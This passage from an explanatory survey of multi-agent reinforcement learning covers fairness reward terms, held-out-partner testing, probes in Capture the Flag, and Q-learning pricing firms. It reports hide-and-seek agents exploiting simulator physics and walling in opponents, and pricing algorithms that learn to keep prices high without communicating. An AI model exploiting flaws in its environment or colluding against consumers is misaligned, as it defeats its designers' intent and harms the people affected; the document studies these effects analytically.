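| Sustainability, S | about 50 | about 10 |
| Peace, P | 2.5 of 4 agents | 4 of 4 agents |

The guarded patch scores well on total reward and sustainability but badly on equality and peace. A researcher who reported only equality and peace would give the highest rank to the population that destroyed its food supply.

The sustainability measure records when agents are rewarded, not how much they collect or what they leave behind. An agent that ate a single apple at step 95 would have a *tᵢ* of 95, a better score than any agent in the example. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a newer set of test games, instead counts the apples left on the map, which is closer to what most people mean by sustainability.

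### Envy and guilt as reward terms

None of these agents had any reward for fairness or restraint. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, added one. They took it from a model of human behaviour that the economists Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. With *rᵢ* as agent *i*'s reward from the game, what the agent learns to maximise is

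*uᵢ* = *rᵢ* − α/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*rⱼ* − *rᵢ*, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*, 0), where both sums are over the other agents *j*.

The α term penalises an agent for having less than others, and the β term penalises it for having more. Hughes and colleagues compare the terms to envy and guilt, but call them reductionist models of both.

Suppose agent A has collected 10 apples and agent B has collected 4, with α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that gave the strongest results.

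- For A: *u* = 10 − 0.05 × 6 = 9.7
- For B: *u* = 4 − 5 × 6 = −26

In this version of the game, the beam imposes a fine that takes 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the user's. If B fines A, the rewards become −40 for A and 3 for B, and B's *u* is 3 − 0.05 × 43 = 0.85. B loses 1, the reward for one apple, but *u* rises by almost 27. Without the two extra terms, the only immediate effect on B would be the loss of 1.

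Agents in these games receive rewards at different times, so comparing rewards step by step would make little sense. Hughes and colleagues instead compare running totals in which older rewards count for less. Each agent observes everyone's total, so these agents, unlike those in Gathering, can tell who is ahead.

The researchers trained groups of five agents in Harvest, their version of the apple commons, and in Cleanup, where apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clear waste from the water supply. Clearing waste earns those agents no direct reward. The guilt term worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents regularly cleaned and the group's total reward was high. It helped only a little in Harvest, even when all five agents had it. The envy term helped a lot in Harvest, where one envious agent out of five was enough to keep the apples growing by fining the others, but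 it had no effect in Cleanup. The fines in Harvest were so heavy that they used up a large part of the group's reward.

Hughes and colleagues have a reasonable explanation for the difference. Cleaning produces apples for others, so it directly shrinks the gap that the guilt term penalises. A fine can discourage overharvesting but doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

They also tested how the fairness terms help. An agent that eats too many apples is rewarded immediately but harms the group much later, and learners find it hard to connect the two. The researchers proposed that the penalties act as an early warning because they arrive at about the time the agent overeats. Delaying the penalties removed the benefit, as this explanation predicts.

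### Social value orientation

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used a different term, from social psychology. Social value orientation describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. The researchers express a division as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

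The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets the same as the others' average, and 90° if it gets nothing. Each agent has a fixed target angle, θ*, and maximises

*uᵢ* = *rᵢ* − *w* · |θ* − θ|

where *w* sets the weight of the social term. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played at a time. In some populations, all agents had the same target. In HarvestPatch, another version of the apple commons, four populations at each target gave these averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

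| Target angle | Label | Total reward | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Individualistic | 588 (102) | 0.90 |
| 45° | Prosocial | 666 (52) | 0.97 |
| 90° | Altruistic | 1,553 (248) | 0.29 |

The altruists collected by far the most apples, but a small part of the population received most of the reward, while most agents specialised in supporting the group. An altruist's social term favours outcomes where others have the apples, but some agents have to end up with them. Agents with the same reward formula therefore learned nearly opposite behaviour.

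McKee and colleagues also trained mixed populations, with targets scattered around an average, and argue that diversity helps. In Cleanup, mixed populations with an average target of 75° collected 1,939 with an equality of 0.87, against 564 and 0.41 for the uniform altruists. But these populations differ in average target as well as diversity. Mixed and uniform populations can be compared directly only at 45°, where the mixed ones collected 764 in HarvestPatch against 666, with a standard deviation of 236. In Cleanup, both collected almost nothing. On these figures, the case for diversity itself is much weaker than the case for a high but varied target.

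### When we can name the motive

We can reasonably speak of an aversion to inequality in these two studies because the researchers wrote it into the reward, so we don't have to infer it from behaviour. They can also vary it to see what it does. In a small side experiment by Hughes and colleagues, one player held all the apples and could press a button that sent the remaining ones to a second player. Pressing it only lost the first player apples. Ordinary learners left the button alone, as a selfish player should, while agents with the guilt term pressed it.

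Even here, the name refers to a term in the training rule, and the behaviour may not match it. The few altruists in HarvestPatch that took nearly everything did so despite a reward term against it. In one mixed population that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher targets left more of the last apples in a patch uneaten, but overall the agents were somewhat more selfish than their targets implied.

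Reasoning in the other direction, from restraint to a fairness term, is not justified. An agent that leaves apples on the ground might do so for several reasons:

- It has a term such as β or θ* in its reward.
- It has learned that overharvesting brings a fine. In Harvest, a single envious agent kept the apples going in groups where the other four had no social term at all.
- It controls the area, and will collect the apples later itself.
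- It is not very good at harvesting yet, like the agents in the naivety phase.

Researchers would need to change the game to tell these explanations apart. If the fines cause the restraint, agents should start to overharvest once researchers disable the beam and continue training. Training has to continue because a fixed policy might keep avoiding fines that no longer exist. If control of the area causes the restraint, opening the area to other agents should end it. An agent with a fairness term might hold back in both cases.

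### Melting Pot and held-out partners

All these agents played with partners they had trained with, so their cooperation might depend on those partners' particular habits. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) set out a standard way to check this using held-out partners, co-players that an agent never met in training. Researchers had already used held-out opponents to test skill in competitive games such as Capture the Flag. Melting Pot extended the idea to social dilemmas and other games, with 21 games and about 85 test scenarios.

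The protocol has four steps:

1. Train a population on a game, with any method and for as long as desired.
2. Freeze the policies, so that they can't learn during the test.
3. Put some of the agents into the same game with background players, which the testers trained separately and gave particular habits.
4. Average the rewards of the agents under test, leaving out the background players.

The agents under test may be the majority, to test whether their way of playing still works when a few strangers join, or the minority, to test whether they can fit in with others. Another test fills every place with copies of one policy to see what happens when everyone behaves the same way.

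In Commons Harvest: Open, a version for 16 players, agents that scored well in training did not score well with unfamiliar background players, who fire often and harvest unsustainably. The table shows the average reward per tested agent for V-MPO, one of the learning algorithms, and for agents that act at random.

| | Training partners | Two strangers | Six strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for own apples | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
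| Rewarded for the group's average | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Random actions | 30.0 | 10.1 | 2.3 |

Among themselves, the agents with a shared reward scored four times as high as the selfish ones. The selfish agents did worse than random, much as in Perolat's tragedy phase. With two unfamiliar partners, the shared-reward agents lost most of their advantage, and with six they scored lower than the selfish ones. The other two algorithms in the study showed the same reversal. When copies of a single shared-reward policy filled all 16 places, the score was 65.9, so the agents had trouble with unfamiliar partners rather than relying on a fixed division of labour.

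The scores measure reward, so they don't show that the agents stopped cooperating. The shared-reward agents may have kept sparing apples that the strangers then ate, or their own policies may have failed in unfamiliar situations. Strangers who destroy patches also leave fewer apples for everybody. Agents that Leibo and colleagues trained specifically for these scenarios, each on its own reward, scored only about 16, so it isn't clear how well any agent could have done. Counting how often the tested agents ate the last apple in a patch would distinguish these possibilities better than the reward does.

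The results depend heavily on the map. In another version of the game, Commons Harvest: Closed, the apples are in rooms that a single agent can defend. There the selfish V-MPO agents averaged 99.4 in training and 91.4 with six unfamiliar agents, while the shared-reward agents averaged 26.1 and 16.3. An agent that controls a room benefits from conserving its apples, so doing this requires no concern for others.

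### How many training runs

The V-MPO scores are also statistically weak because each comes from one training run. The network's starting weights and the actions agents try during learning are partly random. A number called the random seed fixes these chance events, and the same program with a new seed can produce a noticeably different population. Early luck can also affect the rest of training. On one map that Perolat and colleagues divided into walled areas of unequal quality, the agent that first learned to keep others out stayed ahead until training ended.

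The sample size for a claim about a training method is therefore the number of training runs. Playing a hundred episodes with one trained population describes that population precisely but gives no information about what another seed would produce. McKee and colleagues examined the link between target angle and restraint using 100 episodes from one population, which they chose from among those that had performed well, so their result is good evidence about one successful run.

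For their main comparison they trained four populations per setting, which allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty. With *n* runs and a standard deviation *s* between them, a 95 percent confidence interval for the average is

average ± *t* · *s* / √*n*

where *t* is 3.18 for four runs. The more familiar 1.96 applies to large samples and would make the interval much too narrow. If the standard deviations in the paper describe the spread across the four populations, the altruists' total reward in HarvestPatch lies between about 1,160 and 1,950, and the individualists' between about 430 and 750. That difference is hardly in doubt. For the prosocial agents the interval is about 580 to 750, so their advantage of 78 over the individualists could easily be chance. With this much variation, a study would need about 18 runs per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of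 that size.

The number of seeds a study needs depends on the size of the effect and on how much runs vary. A good report gives the number of runs, the result of each one, and an interval that treats runs as the sample. The standard deviation is also useful, but it instead measures how far apart individual runs tend to be. In one of McKee's mixed groups, with an average target of 15°, the standard deviation was 575 around an average of 553, so the average alone would give a poor idea of what any one population did.

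A selected video shows one episode from one run, usually chosen because it was striking. If a behaviour appears in 10 percent of runs, a team that trains ten populations has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one that shows it, and can then film it. Both Perolat and Hughes published videos of their agents alongside group measures. The videos show what a policy looks like and prove that it can arise, but readers need the group measures to judge how common it is.

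Samples have been small partly because training takes so much computing. Guo and colleagues estimate that training on Melting Pot takes either more than 1,000 processors or a great deal of time. SocialJax reimplements games of this kind, including three versions of Commons Harvest, to run on graphics chips. On a machine with 14 processors and one graphics chip, training was at least 50 times faster than with Melting Pot 2.0, released in 2022, so a lab can now do dozens of runs in the time one used to take.

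SocialJax's speed doesn't solve the problem of familiar partners. The agents in its main training curves share one network, so each learns only with copies of itself. Guo and colleagues also provide a slower option with separate networks, which they say keeps agents from all settling on the same conventions.

### Learned social rewards

SocialJax includes social value orientation among its standard methods, so researchers still write social preferences by hand. In their August 2026 study, Caftory and colleagues try to learn these preferences instead. Their method compares pairs of complete episodes and marks as preferred the one that scores higher on a chosen group measure, such as equality or peace. A neural network then learns to predict single-step rewards consistent with these preferences, and the agents train on the predicted rewards.

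Suppose agents eat isolated apples in one episode and spare them in another, and the second episode has the higher total reward. After many such comparisons, the network should predict less reward for eating an isolated apple, without anyone specifying that isolated apples matter. One variant of the method treats every agent in the better episode as a good example, including any that behaved badly. Such errors can average out only over many comparisons.

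Caftory and colleagues report that the method steered agents towards several group measures, and combinations of them, more closely than standard rewards did. They tested it only in Harvest and describe it as a proof of concept. The method also makes the agents' motive harder to identify than inequity aversion does, where the penalty is written in the formula. Here the researchers know which measure ranked the episodes, but a trained network sets the reward at each step, and it may have learned something that only correlates with the measure. The measure itself can also mislead. Agents trained to raise S, for example, could do so by eating late in the episode, whether or not they left any apples to regrow.

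## Emergent skills in hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag

Hughes and McKee added social terms to their agents' rewards. OpenAI used a simpler reward in its hide-and-seek game, based almost entirely on who can see whom, but gave the agents boxes, ramps and walls to work with. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues report in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) that the agents learned to build shelters and to break into them. "Tool use" is a claim about skill rather than motive, but it raises a similar difficulty, because the same action can come from a narrow routine or from a general grasp of what a tool does.

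### The rules of hide-and-seek

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. An agent can move, grab an object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

A game of hide-and-seek lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody scores. At each later step, every hider gets 1 if no seeker can see any hider and −1 otherwise, and every seeker gets the opposite. Agents lose 10 for straying too far outside the arena. They get no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

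Because the rewards are opposed, any improvement by one team lowers the other's reward. Hiders in a sealed shelter each collect 144 over the 144 scoring steps. If a seeker gets in after 40 of those steps and keeps a hider in view for the other 104, each hider ends up with −64. The same shelter now earns a negative score, so training starts to favour whatever keeps the seeker out. The researchers use the term autocurriculum for a sequence like this, in which competing learners keep creating new tasks for each other.

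### Six phases

The agents trained by self-play and shared one policy network. Baker and colleagues describe up to six phases, and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the count for the last phase.

| Phase | Games before it appeared | New behaviour | Why the other team had to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | few | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Hiders in the open are easy to see |
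| Shelters | 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | Chasing no longer brings hiders into view |
| Ramps | 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in | A closed shelter no longer hides anyone |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders first take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | Seekers can't bring a ramp to the shelter |
| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | Locking the ramps is useless while boxes are loose |
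| Surf defence | 458 million | Hiders lock all the spare boxes before building | Seekers have nothing left to ride |

The last defence only partly worked. The hiders' average reward kept falling after they discovered it, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Pairs locked 25 percent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more.

This sequence depended on the arena and the training method as well as on competition. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and put one agent on each team, only two phases appeared, and hiders used boxes as moving shields instead of building with them. With random walls, one agent per team was enough for all six phases. In the timed runs, the standard set-up took 132 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence, while runs that learned from much smaller batches of experience never reached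 it. Training also relied on a second network that estimated future rewards and received information about the whole arena, including objects hidden from the agents. Without that extra information, agents trained with the same amount of computation got no further than using ramps.

### Exploiting the simulator

Box surfing is possible because the simulator's "move" action applies a force to the agent whether or not it is touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box and grips it can therefore move the box along with itself. The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the final phase, and Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that box surfing surprised them. Other agents ran out of the arena behind a shield of boxes or exploited errors in the simulated physics.

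These strategies are exploits from the designers' point of view. The agents learned from the actual transition function, including its errors, and had no information about which effects the designers had intended. For a seeker, climbing a ramp and riding a box are both ways to get a hider into view. Calling box surfing a cheat therefore describes the simulator much more than the agent. Box surfing is emergent in both the weak and the looser sense described earlier.

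In one variant of hide-and-seek, seekers earned a reward of 3 for each food pellet they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort over the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Seekers who couldn't reach the food couldn't reduce the hiders' reward by collecting it. That is enough to explain why training would favour this behaviour, even if it looks cruel to a viewer.

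### Action, skill and understanding

The paper describes agents that "intentionally" change their environment to suit their needs. How much of this claim the evidence supports depends on what "tool use" means. A recording of a seeker dragging a ramp to a wall and climbing it is enough to establish the action. Skill requires the action to work in varied situations, and there is good evidence that it does. The layout changed from game to game, and when the trained policies were tested with somewhat more hiders, ramps or boxes than in training, reward fell only gradually.

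It is a stronger claim that the agents understood what boxes and ramps can do in general. If they did, they should be able to use them for a new purpose, or at least learn to do so faster than an untrained agent. Baker and colleagues tested this with five single-agent tasks that used the same kinds of objects. They took the trained network, reset its final layer to random values, and trained it further on each task (fine-tuning). They compared it with a network that started from scratch and with one that had trained by intrinsic motivation, where the agent is rewarded for novelty. In the version they used as the main comparison, the agent's *N*th visit to a state brings a reward of 0.1/√*N*, so the first visit brings 0.1 and the hundredth 0.01.

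The object-counting test worked differently. The researchers froze the policy and trained only a small new network to read the answer from its memory.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than novelty training |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both comparisons |
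| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to change rooms | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Surround a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as starting from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

The shelter result is the most informative. An agent that had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games learned the shelter task no faster than an untrained network, even though the task scores agents by lines of sight, with a small penalty for each of 100 rays from the edge of the room that reaches the cylinder.

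Baker and colleagues also fine-tuned policies saved from each of the six phases. On the two building tasks, policies from the first phase, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones, so the small advantage on the blueprint task probably didn't come from practice with boxes. Scores on lock and return rose steadily and were 20 percent higher in the last phase than in the first, which suggests better memory and navigation. On object counting, policies from the first phase did much better than everything they were compared with, but the policies lost this ability with later training.

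The researchers' explanation is that the agents' skills are "entangled", meaning so bound up with the original game that fine-tuning can't easily separate them. They suggest that the better results came from reusing what the network had learned to perceive. OpenAI's *emergent tool use* says the agent has a "latent skill" for precise building that it can't use elsewhere without much more training. This description is generous, since an ability that works only in hide-and-seek is more simply called a skill at building shelters in hide-and-seek.

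The tests don't completely rule out broader knowledge. The new tasks had no opponents, and the researchers filled the inputs for other players and for the preparation phase with zeros, so the network received unfamiliar inputs as well as a new goal. Most comparisons also rest on three training runs, too few to be confident about small differences. Still, a general understanding of shelters should have given the agent some advantage in building one.

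Igor Mordatch, another of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the behaviour seemed humanlike but that it wasn't clear the agents organised their knowledge as people do. In the same article, the computer scientist Marc Toussaint asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution can, or to reproduce the ability of people and other animals to solve new problems on the spot. The transfer results look much more like agents fitted to one niche.

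### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained DeepMind's agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. The agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, including people. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) describes the work, which Science published in 2019 as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*.

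Each team tries to carry the other's flag to its own base, and a capture counts only while the team's own flag is at that base. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The map changes from game to game, and each agent sees only the image that a player in its position would see.

One result after 4,500 steps says very little about which steps mattered, and agents that trained on wins and losses alone learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore trained a population of 30 agents on two levels. On the first level, agent *p* learns to maximise

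E [ Σ γ*ᵗ* · *wₚ*(event at step *t*) ],

where *wₚ* gives the agent's own reward for each of 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or a capture by a teammate. On the second, an evolutionary process adjusts these weights to make winning more likely. From time to time the training program compares two agents. If one is clearly weaker, the program replaces its network and weights with copies of the stronger agent's, then raises or lowers a few of the copied weights by 20 percent. Teammates and opponents come from the same population and are usually of similar skill.

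The weights changed as the agents improved. Picking up the flag earned a lot early in training and less later, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture doubled. In *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's public account, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) say that this allows agents to "generate their own internal goals". But the weights set rewards rather than goals, although the distinction is a little less clear than in the foraging game because these networks receive their latest reward as an input and can respond to it during play.

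### Playing with and against people

Forty people with experience of such games played in tournaments that put humans and agents on teams at random. They didn't know which players were agents, and they weren't allowed to communicate. A pair of humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won about 5 percent of the time.

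Some of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions and more accurate tagging. They took about 258 milliseconds to try to tag an opponent who had just appeared, compared with 559 for humans, and hit 80 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for humans. When Jaderberg and colleagues lowered the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still won more often than the humans. For the version of the paper published in Science, they trained agents that saw the game 267 milliseconds late, and they report that strong human players won only 21 percent of their games against these agents.

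In a harder test, two professional games testers could talk to each other and practise against one pair of agents. On a single complex map that the agents hadn't trained on, the testers won consistently after six hours. They studied the agents' preferred routes, drew maps and coordinated captures that avoided those routes. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25 percent of the time, even after twelve hours. The agents' skill thus extended to new maps, but they couldn't effectively counter opponents who had learned their habits on a particular map.

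Jaderberg and colleagues also tested transfer by removing the opponents and having two copies of an agent fetch flags on unfamiliar maps. Without further training, the pair averaged 37 flags a match, compared with 44 for agents that had trained only on this task and 14 for the game's scripted players. These agents transferred better than the hide-and-seek agents, but their new task was also much closer to the game they had trained on.

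In a survey, the participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* reports that the computer scientist Mark Riedl doubted that the agents collaborate as people do, since each agent responds individually to what it observes, while human players can talk to each other. But the humans couldn't talk during the tournament either, so the survey compared the agents with people who were also silent. The ratings reflect how collaborative the agents seemed to their teammates. Every agent's training favoured a win for its team, which is enough to explain helpful play without assuming a further motive.

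### Finding recurring behaviours automatically

People who watch recordings tend to notice behaviour they already have a name for. Jaderberg and colleagues reduced this problem by letting a program sort the play into groups first:

1. Cut the games into clips of two seconds, or 30 steps.
2. Describe every step by 56 yes-or-no facts, such as which room the agent is in, who holds each flag and whether a teammate is visible.
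3. Train a neural network to compress each clip into 128 numbers from which it can approximately reconstruct the facts.
4. Sort the compressed clips into 32 clusters of similar play.
5. Count how often each cluster occurs for each kind of player.

The researchers could then inspect and name the clusters. In one, agents waited in the enemy base for the flag to reappear. In another they defended their own base, and in a third they followed a teammate. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared, while defence of the home base increased towards the end, as the penalty for enemy captures grew. Humans played most like agents that had trained for 200,000 games, less than half of their full training.

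Because the method counts every clip, a striking but rare episode can't dominate the results as it can in a selected video. The names given to the behaviours are still interpretations, because a clip of an agent following its teammate looks the same whether the agent is protecting the teammate or using it as a guide to the flag. Jaderberg and colleagues say that following declined as agents learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. This is plausible, but the counts alone would also fit agents that had learned to find their own way.

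### What a probe can read

To find out what the network registers about the game, Jaderberg and colleagues used probes. A probe is a simple model trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five moments from the recent past to the near future, making 200 in all. If **h** is the list of numbers that make up the agent's memory at some moment, the probe for one question estimates

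probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**v** · **h** + *b*))),

where training the probe sets the weights **v** and the constant *b*. The network itself doesn't change.

The probe scored 91 percent on whether both flags had been dropped away from their bases. Given one moment when they had been and one when they had not, it gave the first a higher probability 91 percent of the time. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the same probe scored 70 percent on an agent trained by ordinary self-play. Some facts could even be read from a single artificial neuron, including one that was active when the agent's teammate held the flag, although nobody had trained the agents to record any of this.

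Jaderberg and colleagues say that an agent "has knowledge of" a fact if a probe can read it accurately. This is weaker than the everyday meaning, because the policy may not use the information. Suppose a network's memory holds one number for whether an opponent is in view and another for whether a teammate has the flag, but the agent acts only on the first, firing whenever it is high. A probe could read the second number perfectly, even though erasing it would not change the agent's behaviour.

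Something similar could happen in the real network. The game shows the status of the flags on screen, so the network receives this information in the image. The network also learned to predict its future rewards, and some rewards are more likely when a teammate has the flag. It might therefore store the fact that a teammate has the flag to make that prediction, without using it to choose moves. The researchers measured how sensitive the agent's choices were to different parts of the image, which helps show what the agent responds to, but not whether its responses depend on the information the probe found.

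### Changing what the probe reads

Testing use requires an intervention, here a change to the network's activity during play. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) treats such interventions as an important check on whether a probe's reading is valid. One common method removes the information. If **u** is the direction that the probe reads, scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces **h** with

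**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **u**) **u**

and watches whether the agent's behaviour changes. Another method writes in different information and checks whether the agent acts on it.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which one player pushes boxes onto targets. It first used probes to find what look like plans inside the network, then altered the network's activity to make the agent form and carry out a different plan. In the third layer, this worked 98.8 percent of the time for plans about the agent's own path and 80.6 percent for plans about the boxes. Changes based on random probes worked 27.8 and 4.1 percent of the time. In the first layer, the figure for boxes was only 56.2 percent, against 31.5 percent for random probes. The random probes are a necessary comparison because changing a network's activity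 in almost any direction can disturb its behaviour, and sometimes produces the expected change by luck.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) recommends similar controls. An edit should change the intended information without corrupting the rest, and researchers should compare it with no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target.

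*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) is closer to Capture the Flag than the Sokoban work is, since Sokoban has no other players. It examines whether agents with memory come to represent their partner's traits when nothing in the training explicitly encourages it. According to the title, they do so only when it matters. If that holds more widely, finding such a representation in one game gives little reason to expect it in another where the partner's traits make no difference.

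Other players also make interventions harder to interpret. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies language models, points out that changing an action alters the history on which all later decisions depend. Measuring an intervention's effect on a single choice can therefore miss its effect on the rest of the game. The study removes information from the network and lets the players continue, so that later effects can appear.

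In Capture the Flag, a researcher could erase the signal that a teammate has the flag, erase an unrelated signal of similar strength for comparison, and play each game to the end. If the agent normally stays near a teammate who has the flag, and stops doing so only when the first signal is erased, its policy would depend on that signal. This would not show that the agent aims to protect its teammate, because an agent that had only learned to stand where opponents are likely to come within range would need the same information.

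## Apparent collusion between pricing algorithms

In a pricing game, researchers can test an explanation of an agent's behaviour by changing its move instead of its network. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues did this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), using pairs of simulated firms that had learned to charge high prices. They forced one firm to undercut the other and recorded how both responded. Economists mostly agree on how the firms responded, but still disagree about whether it was collusion.

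### The market

Two firms sell similar products, each of which costs 1 to make. In every period both set a price at the same time, and firm *i* sells

*qᵢ* = exp((2 − *pᵢ*)/0.25) / [exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

units. The final 1 represents customers who buy neither product, so a firm that raises its price loses some customers to its rival and some altogether. The reward is the profit, (*pᵢ* − 1) · *qᵢ*.

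If the firms met only once, the competitive price would be about 1.47 each. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could earn more by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93 for each product. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reports that each firm earns 0.2229 when both charge the competitive price and 0.3375 when both charge the monopoly price. If they charge different prices, the firm at the competitive price earns 0.3679 and the firm at the monopoly price earns 0.1180. With only these two prices, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a small greed term of 0.03, which is the extra profit a firm gets by undercutting a rival that charges the monopoly price.

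Each firm uses Q-learning, with the same kind of table and update rule as the agents in the foraging game. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period. Without this memory, a firm couldn't respond to a rival's price cut. With 15 possible prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, the table has 225 states and 3,375 entries. Random choices become rarer during training, and the discount factor is 0.95. The firms can't communicate, and the program has no instruction to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues ended a session once neither firm's policy had changed for 100,000 periods, which usually took between 400,000 and several million periods.

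### Measuring the profit gain

To place each outcome between competition and monopoly, Calvano and colleagues used

Δ = (π̄ − π*ᴺ*) / (π*ᴹ* − π*ᴺ*),

where π̄ is the average profit per firm after training, π*ᴺ* the competitive profit and π*ᴹ* the monopoly profit. Firms that earn 0.3203 each, for example, have a profit gain of

(0.3203 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229) = 0.85.

This was the average in the setting Calvano and colleagues examined most closely. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and the average gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely reached the monopoly level. Of the sessions in which both firms settled on the same price, almost a fifth settled on 1.78. The gain fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

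### Why high prices are not enough

A high Δ doesn't require coordination. According to den Boer and colleagues, two firms that choose at random among the 15 prices earn 0.2799 each on average, which gives a Δ of about 0.50. This is because most of the available prices are above the competitive one. Two firms that always charged the monopoly price would have a Δ of 1, even though neither would respond to the other.

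Calvano and colleagues therefore follow a stricter definition common in economics, under which collusion requires a scheme of reward and punishment that gives each firm an incentive to keep its price high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes "genuine" collusion, in which such a scheme sustains the high prices, from "spurious" collusion, in which the algorithms have merely failed to find a profitable price cut. Under this distinction, explaining why the firms keep prices high requires knowing what would happen if one of them cut its price.

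Two controls gave some support to the first explanation. Without memory, firms can't punish, and their profit gain was only slightly above what the spacing of the prices alone would produce. Punishment also deters firms less when they give future profits little weight, and at a discount factor of 0.35 the gain dropped to 0.16. But both changes also affect learning, since removing memory shrinks the table and lowering the discount factor changes how quickly new rewards replace old estimates. Calvano and colleagues use the second effect to explain why the gain rose slightly again at even lower discount factors, which the theory of collusion doesn't predict.

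### The forced price cut

The main test has five steps:

1. Train two firms together until their policies settle.
2. For one period, force firm A to charge whatever price would earn it the most in that period, given B's current price.
3. Let both firms return to their learned policies.
4. Record whether B lowers its price, and how long prices take to recover.
5. Compare A's total discounted profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

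The two-price payoffs show why the last step matters. Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price and A switches to the competitive price for one period. A gains 0.3679 − 0.3375 = 0.0304. If B ignores the cut and prices go straight back up, A keeps that gain. If both firms instead charge the competitive price in the next period, A loses 0.1146, or 0.1089 after discounting. The cut then costs A 0.0785 overall, so one period of punishment is enough to make cutting the price unprofitable.

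In the experiment, the rival responded to a forced price cut of any size by lowering its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and typically reduced the deviating firm's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent.

Calvano and colleagues also found that after a small forced cut, both firms lowered their prices further. They argue that this makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were drifting back to a resting point. Firm A often kept its price low even after it was free to raise it, and they remark that it is tempting to say A was taking part in its own punishment. We can be sure only that, in A's table, a low price had the highest value for that pair of past prices.

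### A pattern that need not be a threat

Den Boer and colleagues showed that two firms can pass this test without a collusive equilibrium. In their example each firm has two prices, high and low, and both start high. Each firm charges the low price only if, in the last period, firm 1 charged low and firm 2 charged high.

If firm 1 is forced to cut its price once, both rules call for the low price in the next period and the high price in the period after that. Firm 1 loses money from the cut at any discount factor above about 0.27. But firm 1's rule never responds to a cut by firm 2, so firm 2 could charge the low price forever and earn 0.3679 per period instead of 0.3375.

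For this pair, forcing a cut on firm 2 as well would expose the gap. In general, a convincing test has to consider every way of deviating, including plans that last many periods. With two prices there are only 256 pairs of strategies, so den Boer and colleagues could work out which ones are equilibria. They then trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learning firms and classified the results:

| What both firms had learned | Share of pairs |
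|---|---|
| Charge high if last period's prices matched, low if they differed | 41 percent |
| Charge high until anyone charges low, then low forever | 2.4 percent |
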